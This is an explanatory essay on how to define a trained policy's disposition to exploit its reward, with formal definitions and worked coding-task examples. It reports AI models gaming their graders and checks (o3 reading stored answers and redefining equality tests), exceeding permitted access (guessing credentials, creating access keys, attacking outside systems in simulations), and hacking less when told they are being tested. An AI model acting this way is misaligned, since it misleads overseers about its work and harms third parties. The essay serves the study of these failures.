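# Defining when a trained policy is disposed to exploit its reward signal

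## Trained policies, proxy rewards and known cases of exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Policies sometimes learn to score well without doing the task their designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking, or exploiting the reward. It is harder to determine whether a policy that has behaved well in every observed case would exploit its reward if conditions allowed than to catch a policy doing so. To say that it would is to claim that the policy has a disposition, in the sense in which philosophers call the fragility of a glass a disposition.

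### Policies and the rewards that shape them

A policy π gives the probability, usually written π(a | s), of taking each action a in each situation s. For a robot arm, s might be a camera image and a might be a set of motor commands. A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far and its action is the next fragment of text, which in recent systems can be part of a command that runs a program or clicks on a screen. The policy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, often billions of numbers, rather than in rules that someone wrote down. It covers every input the network could receive, most of which the network will never encounter.

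During training the policy works through episodes, each one a run at a task from start to finish, and collects rewards along the way, which are just numbers. Its return is the expected total:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce. Training adjusts the policy to increase J.

Suppose a developer trains a language model to repair bugs. The grader, which scores each attempt, runs a suite of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at one bug. Five fail, two repair the bug, and one rewrites the test file so that the tests pass whatever the program does. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. A common family of algorithms compares each attempt's reward with that average. The three passing attempts score 0.625 above it, so the algorithm makes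 them more probable, and the five failures score 0.375 below it, so it makes them less probable. The algorithm gives the rewritten test file the same weight as each real repair because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

The developer wanted working programs, so the true reward would measure whether each program works. It would give 1 to two of the eight attempts and 0 to the other six, for an average of 0.25. The test suite supplies a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for the true one. Each reward has its own return, and further training can raise the proxy return while the true return stalls or falls. The writable test file is a loophole, a feature of the task or grader that lets an attempt score well without doing the intended work. The algorithm learns only from attempts the model makes, so if none of the eight had touched the test file, the update would have neither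 rewarded nor penalized doing so.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard reason for not training on the true reward. It is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers use imperfect measures that are easy to take. An alternative is to learn the reward from human judgements. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly picks the better of two short video clips, a program fits a reward function to those choices, and reinforcement learning then trains on the fitted function. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The fitted function is still a proxy, because it stands in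 for the person's judgement, which in turn depends on what the person can see in a clip.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences, and describes reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch. This description is less precise than the formal definitions, but it is enough to recognise cases of reward hacking.

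### What kind of property a disposition is

A wine glass that stands in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking is still fragile, because fragility concerns what would happen if someone knocked or dropped it. The knock or drop is the stimulus condition, the condition under which the disposition is supposed to show itself, and the breaking is the manifestation. Neither has to occur for the glass to be fragile. A steel cup on the same shelf has never broken either, but people can tell the two apart because they have seen other glasses break and know something about the material.

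A claim that a policy is disposed to exploit its reward has the same structure. The manifestation is an act of reward hacking, and the stimulus is, roughly, a situation that offers a loophole. What counts as the stimulus is much less clear here than it is with a knock. It may be enough that the loophole exists, or the policy may also have to be able to find it. It may also matter whether an honest solution exists, or whether the policy's input suggests that nobody is watching. The documented cases differ on these points.

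### Two early cases

The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

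DeepMind (2020) attributed the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, that means the extra reward equals the change in some fixed value assigned to each situation, so a loop back to the starting point adds no net reward. The targets in the lagoon gave a reward on every lap, so circling became the optimal policy under the reward used in training.

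OpenAI reported no run on a different course, and the case gives little evidence of how the same agent would behave elsewhere. The network had learned one game from its score. On a track with no lagoon, it might have raced fairly well, since the targets would have led it around the course, or it might have been useless. It is hard to say that the agent was disposed to exploit rewards in general, because it had no general concept of a reward or a race.

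*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in a much simpler version of the same situation, using a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 converted into text. In one puzzle, Boat Race, arrow tiles around a circuit give observed reward, and a hidden score tracks whether the agent is really completing laps. The prompts included neither the objective nor the reward rule. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into a pattern of stepping onto one arrow tile and straight back off it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track, and its hidden score averaged 48.42, compared with 12.66 for GPT-5-mini.

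The observed rewards are weak grounds for calling the first model a reward hacker and the second one honest. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also earned more proxy reward, 24.07 against 9.43, so completing laps was the better way to collect points too. Its good behaviour is equally consistent with a policy that does the task and a policy that goes wherever the points are. In another of the puzzles, which tests whether an agent resists being switched off, the same model got a near-perfect hidden score by accident. It mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked it up. Its safe score in that run is very weak evidence of what it would do if it understood the tile.

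The other early case involves human evaluators. In the 2017 work on human preferences, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using a reward fitted to people's choices between video clips. The policy instead learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object. This looked like a successful grasp on video, and the evaluators approved. They could not judge depth from the flat image, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them.

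With the lines in place, hovering in front of the camera should no longer have earned approval. The resulting policy might still fail to grasp objects under a camera without lines, or where some other trick of perspective was available. The fix closed a loophole in one scene, and only testing in other scenes could show whether it also changed how the policy would respond to other loopholes.

### Language models that game their graders

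Unlike the policies that controlled the boat and the claw, recent language models can describe quite well what their designers want, and some of them still hack their rewards. The standard reference is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR ran models on software and AI-research tasks with automatic scoring. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The proxy was a score computed from the kernel's speed and its output's agreement with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish. On another occasion, it redefined the equality test so that any output counted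 as identical to the right one.

METR notes that o3 was not being trained during these runs and received no reward for its scores. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to tests that presumably resemble its training environments. Here, "reward hacking" therefore means a disposition that past reward shaped and that persists without the reward.

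The frequency of hacking varied greatly with the task. METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one suite, HCAST, but on one task from another suite, RE-Bench, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests this may be partly because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get round and perhaps gave the model the idea. Harder tasks and different supporting software might also have contributed. The counts are probably too low. When METR compared its two detection methods on another model's runs, the search for suspiciously high scores missed two hacks that an automated monitor found, and the monitor missed one that the search found.

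Ignorance of the user's wishes does not explain the kernel case, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. Telling o3 to solve a task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts. METR adds that o3 could probably tell these scenarios were contrived, so it might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 hacked in 10 of 10 runs on a training-optimisation task. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but a different instruction, more specific to the situation, reduced the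 count to 3 of 10. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, but the drop is large and suggests that the right wording can matter even where "do not cheat" has failed.

Some cases are hard to classify. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers as if they were stored somewhere, but they were not. METR counted this as reward hacking because training could well have instilled the habit, but conceded that it is unclear whether o3 cheated, since there were no stored answers to read.

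In a later case, a model learned a habit during training and then showed it in a new setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with two levels of safeguards) describes training in which the model earned reward for completing jobs on simulated desktops. In a small fraction of these tasks, the desktop opened on a login screen and the prompt supplied no password. The reward thus favoured episodes in which the model guessed common credentials, such as admin with admin123, or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys to get round the screen. The intended task was to complete the job using only the access the model had legitimately received.

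Anthropic's staff noticed the problem relatively early in the training run by reading transcripts. They then built a test from desktops that had not shown this fault in training. All the Claude models they tested guessed at credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more egregious hacks in around 20% of runs. On further tests for other habits seen in training, such as searching for answer files, Mythos 5.1's rate of reward hacking was around 15%.

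Anthropic also ran a classifier for credential misuse over the same model's training episodes. The classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of environments that the earliest models in the comparison had already trained on. Over the full training mix, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. Some of the gap between these rates and 100% arises because the classifier counts only clear-cut cases. Much of the rest presumably arises because the older environments seldom blocked the model's access. Someone who saw only the results from the fixed set would not have suspected the behaviour.

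The login test kept the obstacle and changed the desktop, so it shows only that the habit carries over to new desktops with the same obstacle. It doesn't show what the model would do at a login page that plainly belonged to a private person, or when there was an honest way to finish the job. One might also doubt that typing admin123 into a login screen is exploitation in the same sense as rewriting a test file. Anthropic reports that its model-based classifiers often could not determine whether an action on these desktops should count as a reward hack.

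In the last case, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues produced the hacking on purpose. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how they trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The proxy was whatever those environments rewarded, and the intended goal was to do the ordinary tasks they set. The model learned to hack the environments, and it went much further in simulated security exercises. In one simulation, it was told that it had access to the real internet, and nothing outside the exercise was in scope. It attacked third-party systems even after describing them as real. In other simulations, it stole credentials and targeted an outside company's servers to get an answer key. The version of the model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

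Yet Qi and colleagues found that the model appeared aligned when an evaluation had no clear grader or offered no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. They interpret it as a reward-seeker, a policy that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The attacks all took place in simulations, which leaves some doubt about real systems, and a model trained on deliberately bad data is at best a plausible stand-in for an ordinary one. Still, it is a strong example of a policy that behaves very differently depending on whether a grader is apparent.

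### Policies that agree in training and differ elsewhere

The bug-repairing model brings out the logic behind these cases. Suppose that throughout its training the test files were read-only, so that rewriting them was impossible, and consider two policies that training might have produced. Policy A always repairs the bug. Policy B repairs the bug when the test file is read-only and overwrites the file when it is writable. Let D be the set of all situations that arise in training. Then

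π_A(a | s) = π_B(a | s) for every situation s in D and every action a.

The two policies therefore produce the same training episodes with the same probabilities, and have the same proxy return and true return in training. No score computed from those episodes can distinguish the policies, however many episodes are collected. They differ only outside D, and one writable file is enough to reveal the difference.

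Real training has produced policies with this structure. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently went on collecting keys it had no use for. This was not reward hacking, since the reward was sound and the agent exploited no flaw in it. But an agent that valued keys only as a means to open boxes would have behaved almost identically in training, so an observer could hardly have told from the training record which of the two had emerged. OpenAI's alignment blog describes the corresponding worry about rewards, that behaviour can look correct on the training distribution while the underlying policy tracks an undesirable proxy.

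A policy's record is still evidence of its dispositions, and sometimes good evidence, because training does not pick at random among the policies that fit that record. Networks tend to generalise in fairly regular ways. In Anthropic's tests, for example, credential-guessing that was rewarded at some login screens also appeared at others. Training that never included writable test files might therefore be unlikely to produce a policy that treats them as a special case. The strength of the evidence depends a great deal on whether the policy ever encountered a loophole. Ten thousand episodes in which it noticed a loophole and left it alone would be much stronger evidence than ten thousand episodes without one.

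It is hard to know which kind of record one has. When Anthropic audited its computer-use environments after the login problem, it found that about half of them either showed reward hacking or had hackable surfaces within reach. Its earlier checks had passed these environments partly because it ran them with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the hacks. A weaker model's clean run in such an environment shows only that the model did not find a hack.

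A second difficulty arises if the policy itself can tell the situations apart. Ngo and colleagues describe policies that would behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where they predicted that nobody would detect it. The record of such a policy would be missing exactly the cases where it hacks. Penalties make the inference less reliable, because punishing the hacks that supervisors catch rewards the ones they miss. Fewer recorded hacks could then mean that the policy hacks less or that it hacks more subtly. METR says of its own tests that if the blatant cheating stopped, evaluators would have to look more carefully before concluding that the problem had gone away.

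Early evidence suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it less likely to exploit a shortcut. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative and says it took a couple of days.

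Developers have already found past records inadequate in practice. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that directly target the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

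## Formal definitions of reward hacking

Before asking whether a policy is disposed to exploit its reward, one has to define which behaviour counts as exploiting it, known as the disposition's manifestation. Researchers have defined reward hacking for pairs of reward functions, for whole policies and for single outputs, and the same behaviour sometimes counts as reward hacking under one definition but not another.

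*AI Finds A Way* (2026) informally divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment is too loosely constrained. The distinction is fuzzy because the reward and the environment both help specify the task. For example, a developer could close the bug-repairing model's loophole by making the test file read-only, which changes the environment, or by having the grader run a fresh copy of the tests, which changes the reward. The formal definitions don't need this distinction because they only compare the proxy reward with the true reward.

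### A coding task with three outcomes

Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of many programming problems. On each attempt, it can solve the problem, fail, or special-case the tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, but works on no other inputs. The grader only runs the tests, so correct solutions and special-cased programs both pass.

| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward | Frequency before training |
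|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fail | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Special-case | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Write J̃ for the proxy return and J for the true return. For a policy that produces the three outcomes with frequencies p_solve, p_fail and p_special,

J̃ = p_solve + p_special and J = p_solve.

The model before training, which will serve as the base policy, has a proxy return of 0.55 and a true return of 0.50.

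### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A proxy reward R̃ and a true reward R are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

A pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable if no such change exists. The rewards in the coding task are hackable. Suppose the base policy π is replaced by π′, which solves 20% of the problems and special-cases the other 80%. The proxy return rises from 0.55 to 1.0, and the true return falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

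A single such pair of policies makes the proxy hackable, even if neither policy has ever been trained. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict definition because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and often stops short of the best policy. They therefore assumed nothing about the path training takes and asked only whether increasing the proxy return could ever decrease the true return.

Their introductory example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room has a true value of 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between the rooms may or may not be hackable, depending on the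 size of those differences. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen alone at 1, when their true values are 2.5 and 3.

The two favourable verdicts hold only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a policy that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the proxy and true reward are hackable once policies can randomize.

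### Why almost every proxy is hackable

This happens with nearly every proxy, and the reason is that return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. Let F_π(s, a) be the visit count of a policy π, the expected number of times it takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for somewhat less. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a),

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. The reward function supplies fixed weights and the policy supplies the counts. In the coding task, where each problem takes one step, the counts are simply the three frequencies.

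If a policy sometimes solves, sometimes fails and sometimes special-cases, moving 0.01 of probability to special-casing from each of the other two outcomes raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01. Because both returns are linear, this shift has the same effect wherever it starts, so every such policy has a close neighbour with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

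The general argument is similar. For any reward function that isn't constant, the small shifts available from a policy either raise its return, lower it, or leave it unchanged, and the neutral shifts form a flat boundary between the other two groups. If two reward functions have different boundaries, some shifts raise one return and lower the other, and any such shift makes the pair hackable. Such shifts are absent only if the boundaries coincide and the same side raises both returns, in which case the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

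Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means there is room to adjust the action probabilities a little in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank every policy identically unless one of them is constant. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) The set of all stochastic policies, those that may choose actions at random, contains an open set. So does the set of policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, so the result still holds if we ignore policies that score badly. In the coding task, a policy that solves 95% of problems and fails the rest has a proxy return and a true return of 0.95. Always special-casing raises the proxy return to 1.0 and lowers the true return to 0.

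A finite set of policies may contain no two that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Suppose a policy can only solve every problem, fail every problem or special-case every problem. The proxy scores solving and special-casing equally, the true reward scores failing and special-casing equally, and both score solving above failing, so the pair is unhackable on this set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some non-constant proxy is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and two non-constant reward functions then either agree on which policy is better or are hackable.

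The finite case is of little help for language models, which normally sample their outputs at random. The pair of rewards becomes hackable again if we add to the three pure policies one that solves half the problems and fails the other half. That policy's proxy and true returns are both 0.5, and switching from it to always special-casing raises the proxy return to 1.0 but lowers the true return to 0.

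*Imperfect World Models* also extends the idea to policies trained inside a world model, a learned simulation of the environment. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulation but worse in reality. Return isn't linear in the simulation's transition probabilities, so the proof compares the slopes of the two returns as the policy changes. The impossibility result for rewards follows as a special case. A policy that exploits its simulator can look just like a reward hacker, with a high training score and poor real performance, even though its reward function is correct.

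Skalse and colleagues think the definition is arguably too strict to be useful. It counts reversals too small to matter, as well as policies with a low proxy return and a high true one, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such policies are mostly harmless because training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. They suggest counting only differences above some tolerance ε, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of this for world models, in which both the gain on one return and the loss on the other must exceed ε. The coding rewards meet the same test for every ε below 0.5, since switching from half solving and half failing to always special-casing raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5. Their hackability therefore doesn't depend on negligible differences, though Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability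 is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

### Policies that do worse than a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition of reward hacking that fits realistic cases should exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies. For example, training on R̃ = −R would make the true return collapse, but nobody would say that the policy had hacked a proxy. They argue that the definition should also set a threshold for poor performance, because a policy with mediocre results is not necessarily reward hacking.

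They meet both needs with a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits:

r = E_base[ (R̃ − J̃_base)/σ̃ × (R − J_base)/σ ] > 0.

Here J̃_base and J_base are the base policy's average rewards per step, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

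J(π) < J(π_base).

In the coding task, the average product of the two rewards under the base policy is 0.50, so their covariance is 0.50 − 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.225. Dividing by the product of their standard deviations, about 0.497 and 0.5, gives a correlation of about 0.90. The test suite is a very good proxy by this measure because the base policy special-cases only 5% of problems. The policy that solves 20% and special-cases 80% has a true return of 0.20, below the base policy's 0.50, so it hacks by this definition too.

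A proxy can correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour and still be badly wrong about things the base policy almost never does, and training often leads to those things. In a traffic simulation used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. With human-like driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Its median true reward was about −57,000, compared with −2,280 for the human-like base policy. In all five environments they tried, including the training of a language model on a learned reward, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained training on the proxy produced a lower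 true return than the base policy's.

Training on the coding task need not end that way. A policy that solves every problem also has a proxy return of 1.0, as does any mixture of solving and special-casing that never fails, so the proxy doesn't distinguish between them. In other tasks, the hack alone can maximize the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The generator produces the worst output only 2% of the time and the other two equally often, so the correlation between true acceptability and proxy reward is about 0.88. But the worst output has the highest proxy reward, so a generator fully optimized for the proxy would always produce it.

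Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that can separate policies with equal proxy returns by how far they have moved from the base policy:

(J(π) − J_base)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J̃(π) − J̃_base)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

The distance χ² is large when a policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. In the coding task, χ² is the sum, over all outcomes, of the policy's squared frequency divided by the base policy's frequency, minus 1. It is 1 for the policy that always solves and 11.88 for the one that mostly special-cases. By the bound, the first policy's true return must be at least 0.76, so a developer can rule out hacking without measuring that return. The bound for the second policy is only 0.19, just under its actual true return of 0.20. Using the bound requires an estimate of r, which a developer can get only with some access to the true reward on the base policy's behaviour.

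### Where the threshold falls

Comparing returns with a base policy can miss a lot of special-casing, as the last column of this table shows.

| Policy | Solve | Fail | Special-case | Proxy return | True return | Below the base policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | – |
| Mostly special-cases | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Special-cases instead of failing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | No |
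| Solves more and special-cases more | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.60 | No |
| Always solves | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |

The policy that special-cases the tests when it would otherwise fail does so on half of its problems. It doesn't count as hacking by Laidlaw's definition, because its true return equals the base policy's. The change from the base policy isn't a reversal in Skalse's sense either, because that requires the true return to fall.

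Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a production system that behaved similarly. A revised prompt that adopted a language-model judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Wahi treats an optimization step that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return as a sign of over-optimization, but says this cannot be a full definition because an exploit may leave the true return unchanged or be present from the start. He therefore also looks at the gap J̃(π) − J(π). In the coding task, the gap equals the frequency of special-casing, which is 0.05 for the base policy, 0.40 and 0.50 for the two policies that escape the threshold, and 0 for the policy that always solves. The gap is informative here because both rewards use the same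 scale. Adding 10 to every proxy reward would widen the gap by 10 without changing which policy scores best.

Wahi's example also didn't involve training the model's weights. He counts revising a prompt, and generating several outputs and keeping the best-scoring one, as further ways to optimize against a proxy. In his notation, a model with a new prompt is a new policy. Anyone who attributes a disposition to a policy therefore has to say whether they mean the weights alone or the weights together with a particular prompt and selection procedure.

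The threshold also depends on which base policy one picks. If the base policy instead solves 70% of problems, fails 30% and never special-cases, the two rewards agree on everything it does and their correlation is 1. The policy that solves 60% and special-cases 40% then counts as hacking, although its behaviour has not changed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. If the base policy is very good, a policy can fall below it and still be useful. A single reference point also does not distinguish policies that fall just below it from those that fall far below it. Hackability does not solve this problem either, because it does not show whether the policy that training produces does any good or harm.

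They propose two reference values that don't depend on a choice of base policy. The baseline value V∅ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent at all. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft world filled with random blocks where a player had built a city. For a number η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

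V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed all the value that made the world people had built better than an arbitrary one. In the grid-world example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so any performance at or below 3.9 is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

This is a measure of harm, and harm and exploitation can each occur without the other. With no agent, the programming problems stay unsolved and the true return is 0, so even the policy that special-cases 80% of them does better than having no agent, unless its passing tests mislead someone who would otherwise have fixed the program. Conversely, an incompetent policy can do catastrophic damage while also earning a very low proxy return. The measure helps decide how much a case of hacking matters, but it cannot identify which cases are hacking.

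Two other recent papers draw the boundary more widely. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if a policy that is optimal for it falls short of the best achievable true return. Every policy in the table with a proxy return of 1.0 is optimal for the proxy, and all but the last fall short, so the proxy is misspecified even where the policy improves on the base. This definition puts the fault in the reward function and leaves open whether the policy is hacking. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use "reward hacking" for something much more common. They prove from five assumptions that any optimized agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. A model that writes correct but undocumented code for a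 grader that only runs tests would qualify. If such neglect is the manifestation of a disposition to hack, every optimized policy displays it, and calling a particular policy disposed to hack does not distinguish it from any other optimized policy.

### Criteria for single outputs

A developer reading transcripts has to decide whether a particular program is a hack, and averages over a policy's outputs are no help with that. A simple criterion is that the output scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward. For an output y to an input x, choose two thresholds α and β and count y as a hack if

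R̃(x, y) ≥ α and R(x, y) ≤ β.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a looser version of this, in which the proxy reward for an action in some situation is much greater than the true reward. The coding task's reward resembles the exploitable test-based rewards studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). In this task, setting α = 1 and β = 0 selects exactly the special-cased programs, including those from the policies that don't fall below the base.

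This definition can also count honest mistakes as reward hacking. Suppose a model writes an ordinary program that crashes on an empty list, and the tests don't include one. The program gets full proxy reward and deserves none, even though it was a sincere attempt. We might still call it a hack if training had made such programs more frequent because they pass the tests, but we couldn't tell that from the program alone.

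The criterion is also difficult to apply because it needs a true score for every output. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call a response a hacking sample if it earns the proxy reward when a loophole is present but fails once the loophole is removed. They planted the loopholes themselves, in mathematics and programming tasks, so they knew what to remove. Some loopholes were in the grader, which accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer in one version of the mathematics task, and any program containing the keyword "else" in one version of the programming task.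 Others were in the prompt, such as a correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number.

Exploiting a flaw in the grader is easy to detect by scoring the same response again with a sound grader. If a model works out that the answer is 48 but writes −48, the response passes with the flawed grader and fails with the sound one. Rescoring does not detect copying from a leaked answer, because the response is correct and a sound grader would accept it. To detect copying, Wang and colleagues put a wrong answer in the prompt and checked whether the model failed. They describe this test as stricter than removing the leaked answer. A model that can solve the problem but copies an answer when given one would succeed with no answer in the prompt and fail with a wrong one.

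Regrading a response tests only that response, whereas changing the hint requires running the model again on a new input. The label on the original response then depends on what the policy does in a different situation, which makes it a small claim about a disposition. This test can also go wrong in ways that regrading can't. A model might solve the original problem honestly but defer to a wrong hint on the second run because it treats the hint as reliable. Its original response would then be wrongly counted as a hack.

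Loophole removal avoids some of the trouble with true scores, and it usually doesn't count the program that crashes on an empty list as reward hacking if the known loophole was special-casing. But it requires knowing the loophole and being able to remove it without changing the task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces among the common sources of reward hacking. On a true-or-false question, a model that guesses gets the full reward half the time. The loophole is the format of the question, and removing it means asking for a proof or an open answer, which is arguably a different task. The threshold criterion doesn't solve this problem if the true reward depends only on the answer, because a lucky guess is correct.

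Wang and colleagues also define a hacking model as one that trains with access to loopholes and earns more reward than a model trained on the same task without them, with each model scored by its own grader. Taken literally, this definition would include a model that never used a loophole but happened to learn to solve more problems. Their tests with altered hints are evidence against that explanation in their experiments, because the hacking model copied the hint and failed when they removed or replaced it.

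### From hacking in one environment to a disposition

Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, given an environment and a set of policies. The tests in the coding task are hackable whether the model in use special-cases every problem or none. Hacking in Laidlaw's sense is a property of a policy's behaviour in one environment, measured against a base policy. The criteria for single outputs apply to outputs the policy has already produced. None of these definitions establishes what the same policy would do under other conditions.

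While the test file is read-only, neither policy A nor policy B from the bug-repair example counts as reward hacking under these definitions. Neither falls below any base policy, and no output of either meets the threshold criterion or depends on a loophole. But B would overwrite the file if it could. Conversely, the policy that special-cases 80% of its problems might solve all, some or none of that 80% if the tests were hidden, and its record doesn't show how many.

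## The simple conditional analysis and the problem of finks

Policy B in the bug-repair example would overwrite the test file if the file were writable, and policy A would not. The simplest account of dispositions rests on conditionals of exactly this kind. Philosophers call it the simple conditional analysis:

A thing x is disposed at time t to respond to stimulus s with response r if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t.

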